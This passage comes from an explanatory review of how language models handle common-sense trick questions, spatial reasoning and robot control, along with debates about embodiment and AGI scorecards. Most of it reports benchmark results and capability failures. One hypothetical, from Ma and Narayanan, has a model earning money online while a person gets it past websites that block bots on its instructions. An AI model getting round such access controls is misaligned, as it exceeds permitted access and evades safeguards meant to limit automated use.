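Li and colleagues also used pairs of questions. One question involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes that hidden condition and reverses the answer people prefer. Similarly, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk. These changes help distinguish a model that has noticed the condition, and so should change its answer, from one that merely favours the car.

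They started with 141 such pairs, had five people judge each version, and kept 100, all of them pairs where at least four of the five agreed on the answer. In July 2026 they put each question to ten models seven times. Sixteen of the pairs were of the car-wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Car-wash type, condition applies | All types, condition applies | All types, condition removed |
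|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 99 | 88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96 | 99 | 81 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 94 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 87 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 92 | 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28 | 80 | 61 |
| Human raters | – | 96 | 90 |

By the summer of 2026, leading models no longer all failed this kind of question. Two got it right every time, but GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time on the car-wash type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models gave the right answer, to drive, only 46 percent of the time on average.

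The last column contains the more surprising mistake. Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but in 18 percent of its answers it acted on a condition that was no longer there. Some of its perfect score therefore came from caution. Li and colleagues measure what is left with a simple subtraction:

selectivity = share of cautious answers when the condition applies − share of cautious answers when it does not

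For Opus 4.6 this is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 1 − 1 = 0. The human raters scored 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.88. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which questions stayed in the test.

The original car-wash question is not among the hundred because it failed validation with the human raters, even after a rewrite. The raters may have objected to the wording or to the version without the condition, but the failure is a reason to be careful about assuming that people find these questions trivial.

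### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, which began in 2024, is a broader test of this kind. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some deliberate tricks. Each question has six possible answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times and the score is the average. The project has published only a small sample of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the rest.

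In 2024, GPT-4o scored 17.8 percent on SimpleBench and o1-preview, the first reasoning model on the list, scored 41.7 percent, according to the project's page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 62.4 percent in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent that November. Doroshenko noted in his newsletter that Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6 percent.

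Models may have passed the human baseline of 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, but the evidence is a page that nobody has been able to check. In *SimpleBench* (2026), Tabbit, a web browser company, describes a September 2026 copy of the leaderboard on which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 percent. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified. Later text on SimpleBench's page still lists Claude Fable as the top model.

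The question matters less than it seems, because the baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance alone makes the average of 83.7 uncertain by about five points in either direction, and differences between the nine people add to that. The best models of 2026 score roughly at the level of an ordinary adult on this test, while the best models of 2024 scored far below it.

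How much of the rise is due to reasoning? The leaderboard has four pairs of related models, with scores in percent:

| Models | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.9 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 18.9 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 26.3 | 39.6 |

The ordinary models also got a prompt to think step by step, so the table compares a short chain of thought with training to write a long one. Three of the pairs gained 12 or 13 points. The Claude pair, which gained 1.5 points, is the fairest comparison because it is one model with its reasoning mode off and on. In the other pairs, the reasoning version also had other training. A March 2025 update to DeepSeek V3 scored 27.2 percent without long reasoning, which closed most of the gap between the original V3 and R1.

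Size and general training seem to matter at least as much. The small reasoning model o3-mini was strong in mathematics but scored 22.8 percent here, while the much larger GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, scored 34.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also lacked that training, matched o1-preview.

### Where a chain of thought helps

Older research would lead us to expect a small gain on common sense. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues gathered results from more than 100 papers comparing answers with and without a chain of thought, and tested 14 models themselves on 20 sets of questions. In the published results, writing out the steps added about 14 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. On everything else, including common sense, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

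On MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, up to 95 percent of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's answer. A chain of thought helps a model keep track of a calculation, and most everyday questions do not involve a calculation.

The finding still holds when the prompts change. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step before answering their paired questions, selectivity barely changed (by −0.013 to +0.009). Two of the four, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, write a chain of thought anyway, so the instruction may have been redundant for them. The researchers also tried asking the models to list the conditions for success or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable gain, and it was small: R1 improved by 0.041 when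 it broke down the goal.

Performance got worse when another prompt asked the models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing or unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still work. R1's accuracy hardly changed when a hidden condition applied, but it began to report many conditions that did not apply, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Similarly, more effort made the small model o3-mini find false beliefs in Sally and Anne stories that contained none.

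The evidence is thinner for models trained to reason. The SimpleBench pairs suggest a gain of between 1.5 and 13 points, which is larger than Sprague and colleagues found for everyday questions but can't be separated from the effects of other training. Li and colleagues did not vary how long the models could reason. Doing so on paired questions, with everything else held fixed, would settle the matter.

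### When thinking makes people worse

People sometimes do better when they do not think in words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models with and without a chain of thought on versions of six tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation makes people perform worse.

On three of the tasks, the models got worse too:

- In one, the test-taker sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and then judges whether new strings belong with them. People do better going by feel than trying to state the rules. The largest drop in the study came here, where o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering straight away.
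- In another, the task is to pick out a face seen earlier. Describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it, and the models that could take images also did worse when they reasoned first.
- The third involves learning labels for objects when a tempting rule has exceptions. Models that reasoned kept going back to the rule, and some needed more than four times as many passes through the list to learn it.

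The other three tasks did not show the same consistent harm. In one, people judge how far a glass can tilt before the water spills, and they do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. In another, they choose the best of several apartments, each with a long list of features. People who deliberate lose track of the features, but a model has the whole list in its prompt. In the last, people who try to explain how two conflicting statements could both be true become worse at noticing the conflict.

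Tasks where models and people both get worse are weak evidence that the two think alike, because a rule that is hard to put into words will trip up anything that reasons in words. The tasks where they diverge are better evidence of what each has to work with. Someone choosing an apartment is short of working memory, while a model is not. Someone tilting a glass can draw on years of pouring drinks, which a language model has only read about. Researchers who counted only the matches would overestimate how human-like models are. If they counted only overall scores, they would miss that a long chain of thought hurts a model's performance on some tasks but not others, and that this pattern only partly matches the one in people.

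### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model may recommend walking to the car wash because it lacks the information that a car has to be there, or because it has this information and does not use it. More reasoning might help the model use information it already has, but it cannot supply a missing fact.

Jo's experiment separates the two fairly well. Adding facts to the prompt, such as the model of the car and where it was parked, raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 30 percent. Asking the model instead to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised it to 85 percent. That prompt contained no information about the car, so the model must already have had the knowledge. Stating the task before choosing an action was apparently enough to make it use that knowledge most of the time. Each figure comes from only 20 tries, but the gap is large.

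The effect is fragile. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same instructions on their own. When the instructions were part of a long prompt like those companies use in real products, the score fell to between 0 and 30 percent. In one of those conditions, 7 of the model's 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven also recommended driving.

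Li and colleagues partly explain how a model can mention the decisive fact and then ignore it. They studied seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They measured how much each model favoured "walk" over "drive" when it had to answer without any chain of thought, while they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the choice should depend on distance.

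At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for the coffee shop, and about 130 times for the car wash. The purpose of the trip greatly changed the odds, but not nearly enough to make "drive" the more likely answer for the car wash. The shortest tested distance at which "drive" became more likely was 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash. Distance is irrelevant to a person who has understood the car wash question, but the model's answer changed with distance, as if the need for the car were one consideration among several, to be balanced against the shortness of the walk.

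All seven models showed this pattern. Only GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right at 100 metres, and it did so because it hardly favoured walking even to get coffee.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim about unused knowledge in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 requests that combine something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, with plenty of numbers that make a calculation seem necessary. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight models scored below 30 percent. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

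Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, did this in 44 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again without the misleading task. More than 90 percent of the answers were then right, and the researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers asked again only where R1 had already mentioned the problem. In about 60 percent of cases R1 never mentioned it, and nobody tested whether the model had the relevant knowledge. It would be surprising if R1 lacked the information that lighters fail underwater, but the experiment does not establish that it has it.

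Together, the results favour the view that models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it, at least for familiar objects such as cars and lighters. Better reasoning can therefore help, but only to a limited extent. A chain of thought that starts by stating the purpose can lead to the right answer, while one that starts from the distance produces a longer defence of the wrong one. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to start with the purpose, since it mostly makes models more reliable at things they can already do sometimes.

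### The dispute over patched failures

Gary Marcus has collected failures like these for years. In 2020 he and Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, sniff it, and are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and die. Marcus argues that models make such mistakes because they learn how words go together but not how the world works, and that larger models will keep making them.

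The usual reply is that each published failure is soon fixed. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that GPT-3 could correctly answer many of the questions Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures. Marcus responds that a published example may end up in the training data, in which case the next model has learned only the answer to that example.

The car-wash question is a good test because we know when it became famous and researchers have since written many variants. If developers had merely taught their models to say "drive", models from both before and after February 2026 should fail the variants, and models should say "drive" even when the car is not needed.

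None of these fits the evidence well. R1 came out in January 2025, a year before the question spread, and it answered 85 percent of the car-wash type correctly in Li and colleagues' test. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly, although the questions were new. Across the ten models, needless caution was no more common on the car-wash type than on other types. Rising scores on SimpleBench, whose questions are mostly secret, also point to general improvement.

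GPT-5.4's answers are the best evidence for Marcus's view. In a small Opper poll that used the wording *I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50m away*, it said to drive. When the testing site hardprompts gave the distance as 100 metres, it said to walk. A model that had memorised the famous wording would behave like this, but so would one that is right about half the time, which is the rate Li and colleagues found. The Opper poll also suggests that seeing the puzzle isn't always enough to solve it. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web before it answers, found a discussion of the 100-metre version and still recommended walking.

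But general improvement has not eliminated failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 99 percent of the time when a hidden condition applied in Li and colleagues' questions, but avoided only 14 percent of the traps set by Wu and colleagues. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues rewrote their requests until a strong reasoning model failed on them. They say their test is designed to expose weaknesses and does not estimate how often these happen in everyday use.

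A search of that kind would find human failures as well. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know it was Noah. They fall for this because Moses is so similar to Noah, and they rarely notice the mistake. The existence of traps therefore cannot show that models lack common sense. But the kind of trap that works on models counts against their having human-like common sense, as when they overlook the need for the car because the car wash is close.

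## Embodiment: space, objects and robots

A language model can work out that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but it can't drive the car there without a body. In 2026 several general language models moved real robot arms with some success, although we might expect better reasoning to help least with physical skills, since people learn most of them by practice rather than by reasoning.

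### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and on intelligence tests, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers now use the term "Moravec's paradox" to mean that skills easy for a toddler can be harder for a machine than tasks adults find difficult.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' ability to see, balance and grasp over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. Crossing a room feels easy because we don't notice the enormous amount of work the brain does, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

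The paradox persists despite many advances in robotics. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can is still "very, very difficult".

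Physical skill is also hard to learn from text, because experts often can't describe what they do. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026), a Harvard graduate student who has implanted lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times struggles to explain to an undergraduate where to aim. "You go based on vibes," she says. Little of that knowledge can have made it into language models' training text.

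### Remembering a room

After one visit to a friend's flat, you can probably say what is next to the kitchen and whether a large sofa would fit by the window. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can do this from a video. Its test, VSI-Bench, has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Some ask how many cabinets there are, which object is closest to another, or how to get from one place to another. Others ask for a measurement, such as the height of a stool.

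A near miss on a measurement should earn some credit, so the researchers compare the error with ten limits, from 50 percent of the true value down to 5 percent:

score = number of limits that the error stays below ÷ 10

If a table is 100 centimetres long and the model estimates 88, the error is 12 percent. That is below eight of the limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

People averaged 79 percent, about 33 points more than the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On questions about layout and the order in which things appeared, people scored 94 to 100 percent. The gap was much smaller on questions about sizes and distances, which people are not very good at estimating either.

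Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of adding reasoning. A chain of thought lowered the average score by about 4 percent, as did a simple Tree of Thoughts, in which the model chose between plans and then between three answers. Taking the most common answer from five chains lowered it by 1.1 percent. On estimates of room and object size, scores fell by 8 to 21 percent.

About 71 percent of Gemini's errors came from spatial reasoning, not from misreading the video or the question. In one video, the camera turned right from the edge of a bed towards a window. The question was about someone who had walked from the door to the bed and would have to turn left to face the window. Gemini answered "turn right" because it used the camera's point of view.

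A different intermediate step, marking each object's position on a ten-by-ten grid before answering, did help. It raised the model's accuracy on questions about which objects were closer from 46 to 56 percent. Given a correct map, the model reached 66 percent, or 78 percent if the map had a finer grid. In the model's own maps, the distance between neighbouring objects was right 64 percent of the time, but the distance between objects far apart was right much less often. The model seems to have represented several small areas without combining them into a layout of the whole room.

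The model also writes down its map before it answers, so the experiment shows only that sentences were the wrong form of reasoning for spatial questions, not that reasoning first is useless for them. Thought tracing similarly improved answers about beliefs by making the model record who had seen what. But the researchers report the benefit of maps for only one type of question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before developers trained models to reason at length.

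### Children in a virtual arena

Answering questions about a space is easier than acting in one. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put three models in control of a ball in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tests from animal psychology. The ball has to reach green and yellow spheres, which represent food, and avoid red ones. In the easiest tasks, the food is in plain sight. In harder ones, it disappears behind something and the player has to remember that it still exists, or the player needs a tool to get it.

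The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each received a picture of the arena and replied with commands to think aloud, turn or go forward. If a model detected no food, it might reason that the food was behind it and then turn 180 degrees. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten did the same 40 tasks.

The models completed some tasks on the two easiest of the ten levels, succeeded occasionally beyond those, and scored close to zero on the hardest. The children did clearly better. Showing the models a worked example, much like the short video the children had watched, made no notable difference overall.

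The controls explain some of this gap. A model got a new picture only after its commands had finished, so if it turned 180 degrees, it could miss food at 90 degrees. The children could correct their course at any moment. They could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task afresh and had at most 30 turns to complete it. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that the difficulty of steering may have hidden what the models understood.

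Navigation seems to have improved since then. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models direct a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. However, this test was easier on the models, because they could write code to control the robot and had five practice runs for each task.

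### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a real building with real people. Their company, Andon Labs, gave the models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The models only had to decide where to drive, what to photograph and what to write to the people there. For comparison, three people steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

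The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for four of the six models:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 67 |
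| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 95 |

Each model tried each task only five times, so a score of 40 percent means two successes. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 percent on route planning to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls until the robot happened to drift round the corner.

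Some failures were spatial. Claude turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of a paper bag, lost track of which way it was facing, and wrote "I'm lost!" before giving up. But the two tasks with the lowest scores involved people. When the user wasn't at the marked place, no model noticed and asked where he was. Grok 4, from xAI, announced the delivery and went back to the charger six seconds later, before anybody could have taken the butter. Like o3 in the persuasion game, these models failed to find out something they needed to know about a person.

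The models also lacked a sense of their own body. They would direct the robot down a flight of stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels.

In HomeBody, a 2026 project from Stanford and Caltech, the newer model GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. The robot threw away spoiled milk and fetched someone's tablets from a drawer without being told where they were. It had first explored the room and built a digital copy, which kept track of objects that were out of sight. In effect, software supplied the complete map that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not draw. The team has shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so we can't tell how close this comes to the 95 percent that people scored in the butter test.

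### Planner and controller

Gemini ER 1.5 is one of two models in Gemini Robotics 1.5, a robot system from Google DeepMind. In systems of this kind, a language model plans the task. For example, if asked to clear a table, it might decide to start with the cup. A vision-language-action model, the controller, then turns camera images and the planner's instruction into gripper positions and joint angles. Sharrock and colleagues argue that the controller limited what robots could do in 2025, since the company Figure used a fairly small planner to demonstrate a robot unloading a dishwasher.

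Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically to reason about physical scenes, yet it succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, while the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30. The difference could easily be chance, and Gemini ER 1.5 may also be based on a smaller model, judging by its speed. The result doesn't show that the training did harm, but it gives no sign of a large gain either.

HomeBody does not use a trained controller. Astra selects one of five skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and where to use it. A laptop then calculates how the arm should move. Other researchers have gone further and let a language model choose every position of the robot's hands.

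*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tried this with Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, and compared it with 40 models built for robots. The scores are out of 100 and include credit for unfinished tasks. DM0.5 was the best of the specialised models:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 33.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| Long tasks | 21.5 | 33.7 |
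| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 |
| Open tasks | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| Average | 29.0 | 24.9 |

Astra came first overall, a great advance on GPT-5.5, which scored 1.1. But it beat DM0.5 in only two of the five categories, and DM0.5 would have won by 30.5 to 27.6 without the open tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra excelled at tasks that required some "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models were good at precise movements but struggled with the tasks that required book smarts.

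### Reasoning longer with a real arm

Simulations leave out sagging arms and badly calibrated cameras. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, therefore tested nine models on a real robot with two arms. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each attempt worked like this:

1. The model gets the instruction, views from three cameras and the current position of the arms.
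2. It chooses a target for each hand, consisting of three coordinates, three angles and how far to open the gripper.
3. A program calculates the joint angles that would put the hands there, a step known as inverse kinematics.
4. Safety checks limit the movement, and the arms move.
5. The model sees what happened and chooses again, up to 40 times.

Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 48.4 percent, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores count partial progress, and the models rarely finished a whole task. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate can't last long, since 48.4 percent can double only once more.

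The study offers some of the most direct evidence on whether reasoning longer helps a robot. Opus 5.5 gained about ten points, rising from 38.2 percent at high reasoning effort to about 48.3 percent at extra-high effort. Astra showed no clear gain, scoring 1.9 points less at extra-high effort than in the better of its two high-effort runs.

The scoring also favoured slow reasoning, because the limit was on actions, not time. But delay can cause other problems for a physical robot. Argon sometimes reasoned for so long with the robot's arms stretched out that a motor overheated and the attempt ended.

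The bowl-stacking task shows how good reasoning can help a robot. The bowls were too wide to grasp whole, so the gripper had to pinch the thin rim. Its sensor gave the same reading for a good pinch as for an empty one, so a model could tell them apart only by trying to lift the bowl. The five stronger models did this consistently and stacked the bowls in at least 70 percent of attempts. The four weaker ones often misread the sensor, let go of a bowl they were already holding, and succeeded in at most 25 percent of attempts. The stronger models may also be better at things other than reasoning.

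Leet and colleagues did not test people with the same controls. People might also be clumsy if they had to type seven numbers for each hand, using a few camera images. Butter-Bench gave people the same tools as the models. Until somebody does the same with robot arms, we can't say how far below human performance 48 percent is.

### Letting go and gripping again

Most of what hands do depends on contact, which is where Astra's performance fell away. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, sorted 16 household tasks by the kind of contact they need and had Astra try each one three times with real arms:

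- Five tasks required only a suitable grip and good alignment, such as hanging up a hat or nesting two cups. Astra succeeded in 80 percent of attempts.
- Seven also required the right force, such as wiping a whiteboard or handling jelly without damaging it. Astra succeeded in 47.6 percent.
- Four required the robot to let go and make contact again without losing its progress, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Astra failed every time.

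Astra failed twelve times in a row. That is too few attempts to prove that it can never do such tasks, but it also failed all twelve attempts in a matching simulation. It would turn the cap a little and then not finish.

The models controlling the humanoid robot in the Artificial Analysis test had similar trouble. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, played a toy piano perfectly, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them the dish was fragile.

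Better control software can remove some of these failures without any change to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, the group behind the real-arm study, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let it adjust its speed and send several movements at once, it succeeded in all 10, typically in 4 minutes. In the real-arm study, where the bottles were almost out of reach, the models stood at least one bottle upright in only 6 of 180 attempts. As with the ARC games, the same model's results can depend heavily on the software around it.

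People don't consciously reason about how to grip an object. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) describe human movement as the work of many layers, from the spinal cord, which acts within milliseconds, to the cortex, which makes long-term plans. When a glass starts to slip, your fingers tighten before you think about it. A robot whose language model directs a fast controller is therefore more like a person than one whose language model chooses every hand position. Better reasoning can't replace the fast layers, but it may help to build them. Leet and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which models controlled simulated robots more reliably when they wrote or trained a controller than when they chose each action themselves.

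### The case for a body

None of these results settles whether intelligence needs a body. A robot that handles objects badly might still be intelligent, as many clumsy people are.

Fellous and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, propose that general intelligence does need one. They give three main reasons:

1. Humans and animals are the only generally intelligent beings that everyone agrees on, and all of them have bodies.
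2. In a broad sense, intelligence is behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing world. Octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees have it without human language, and our own abilities evolved from ones like theirs.
3. By acting on the world, an agent gains experience of how the world responds, with rewards and punishments that mean something to it. This lets it adapt when conditions change.

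The first reason is weak because those beings are all made of living cells too, and few people would conclude that intelligence requires cells. The second is good evidence that intelligence doesn't need language. But if intelligence is defined to include surviving and reproducing, it requires a body by definition, and we learn nothing about whether a program without one could reason, plan and understand people.

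The third reason is the strongest because it describes a way of learning. It supports the need for interaction, but not necessarily for a physical body. Fellous and colleagues accept simulated bodies, as long as the system senses and acts on its surroundings, is subject to physical constraints and keeps its identity over time. They present their conclusion as a hypothesis and don't claim that a body would be enough.

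### The case for grounding alone

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that only the connection between symbols and the things they stand for is necessary. They define intelligence as having four abilities and ask what each one requires:

- Motivation requires ranking some situations above others. Patterns among symbols give no such ranking, so it has to come from something outside them.
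- Prediction doesn't even require grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
- Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes. The surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they need not be physical.
- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a way to find better actions. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level like this, with no body.

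None of the four requires a body, but three require grounding, and Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires it too. They imagine a language model that has to earn money on the internet. It could sell small programs, compare how much each earns, and try new ideas. A person would transfer money and get the model past websites that block bots, but only on the model's instructions.

The argument depends heavily on its list of four abilities, and anyone who adds skill with objects to that list will reach a different conclusion. Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may need a body, but they deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. They also exclude emotion, consciousness and the ability to form new goals, which they consider specific to human intelligence. So even if they are right, a model without a body could be intelligent without being human-like.

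The two papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use "embodiment" differently. For Ma and Narayanan, it means being present in physical space. The ball in Animal-AI has no body in that sense, but Fellous and colleagues could count the ball itself as a body. Both papers accept that an agent has to act and learn from the results. They still disagree about agents like the one on the internet, which acts in a world without space or objects. Even there, Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to come first from embodied systems, because a digital world rich enough to replace the physical one would be very hard to build.

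### Minds in bodies that cannot move

Severe paralysis is a test of the claim that thought needs a body. After a stroke in his forties, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little more than his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking. His thinking at that time did not depend on moving his body.

Bauby had already used his body for four decades, and a body may matter most while a mind is developing, so a better test is someone who could never move normally. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth and could not speak or use his hands. He typed with a pointer attached to his head, published a book of poems and stories at fifteen, and later won a major British literary prize for his autobiography. A rich understanding of language and people evidently doesn't require years of handling objects.

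But despite his paralysis, Nolan could see, hear and feel, and other people carried him around and responded to him. He also inherited a brain that evolution had shaped for controlling a body. His case counts against the view that each mind must learn by moving and handling things for itself, but it doesn't show that a mind could develop from text alone, with no senses.

A language model might inherit something comparable from its training text, because the people who wrote it had bodies and described stairs, hot pans and wet floors. Researchers can test how much of their experience survives in the writing.

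### Learning to predict the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, believes that too little survives. Like Tenenbaum, he stresses how much babies and animals learn about their surroundings without language. In a 2022 paper LeCun proposed a different kind of system, with a world model at its centre. A world model predicts what will happen next if the system acts in a certain way:

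next state = f(current state, action)

f stands for what the system has learned about how the world behaves. To move a cup from the edge of a table, the system would predict that pushing it makes it fall, predict the result of lifting it instead, and choose the action with the better result. This is a search, as in Tree of Thoughts, but the branches are predicted events instead of sentences. LeCun wants the system to learn f largely by watching the world, and to predict only what matters, such as the cup falling but not the shape of every splash.

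Ma and Narayanan place LeCun in a middle position, on which an agent could build its world model in a realistic simulation, without a physical robot. On this view, better reasoning is not enough for a language model, because its search can only be as good as its predictions of what each action would do.

Defenders of language models reply that predicting text already produces a partial world model. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity, although nobody had trained the model to draw maps. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sketches of rooms were fairly accurate for objects close together, which also suggests a partial model of space.

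A map shows where things are, but a world model in LeCun's sense must also predict what happens when you push them. The robot arms are a better test of that ability. Leet and colleagues report that the models usually knew what to do next and how to recover when an action failed, which would be hard without some ability to predict the results of an action. But even the strongest models knocked objects off the table and bumped the safe shut before they had finished filling it. Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved side of a pen lid and sent it flying out of reach. These models can predict a good deal about what will happen in a room, but they often fail to predict how an object will move when the robot grips it.

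## Two scorecards for general intelligence, and the claim that it has arrived

Most of the tests so far cover one faculty each. How much a gain in one faculty matters for general intelligence depends on how we combine them, and two groups of researchers have drawn up scorecards that do this. Others argue that general intelligence has already arrived, and that it never required some of the abilities language models lack.

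### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult's mental versatility and skill. The paper uses human intelligence tests to specify what that includes. For over a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and looked at which results go together. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to understand difficult passages, so tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension probably draw on the same broad ability. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory classifies such abilities, and nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

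Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from this theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | Examples of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, theory of mind | 0 | 7 |
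| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
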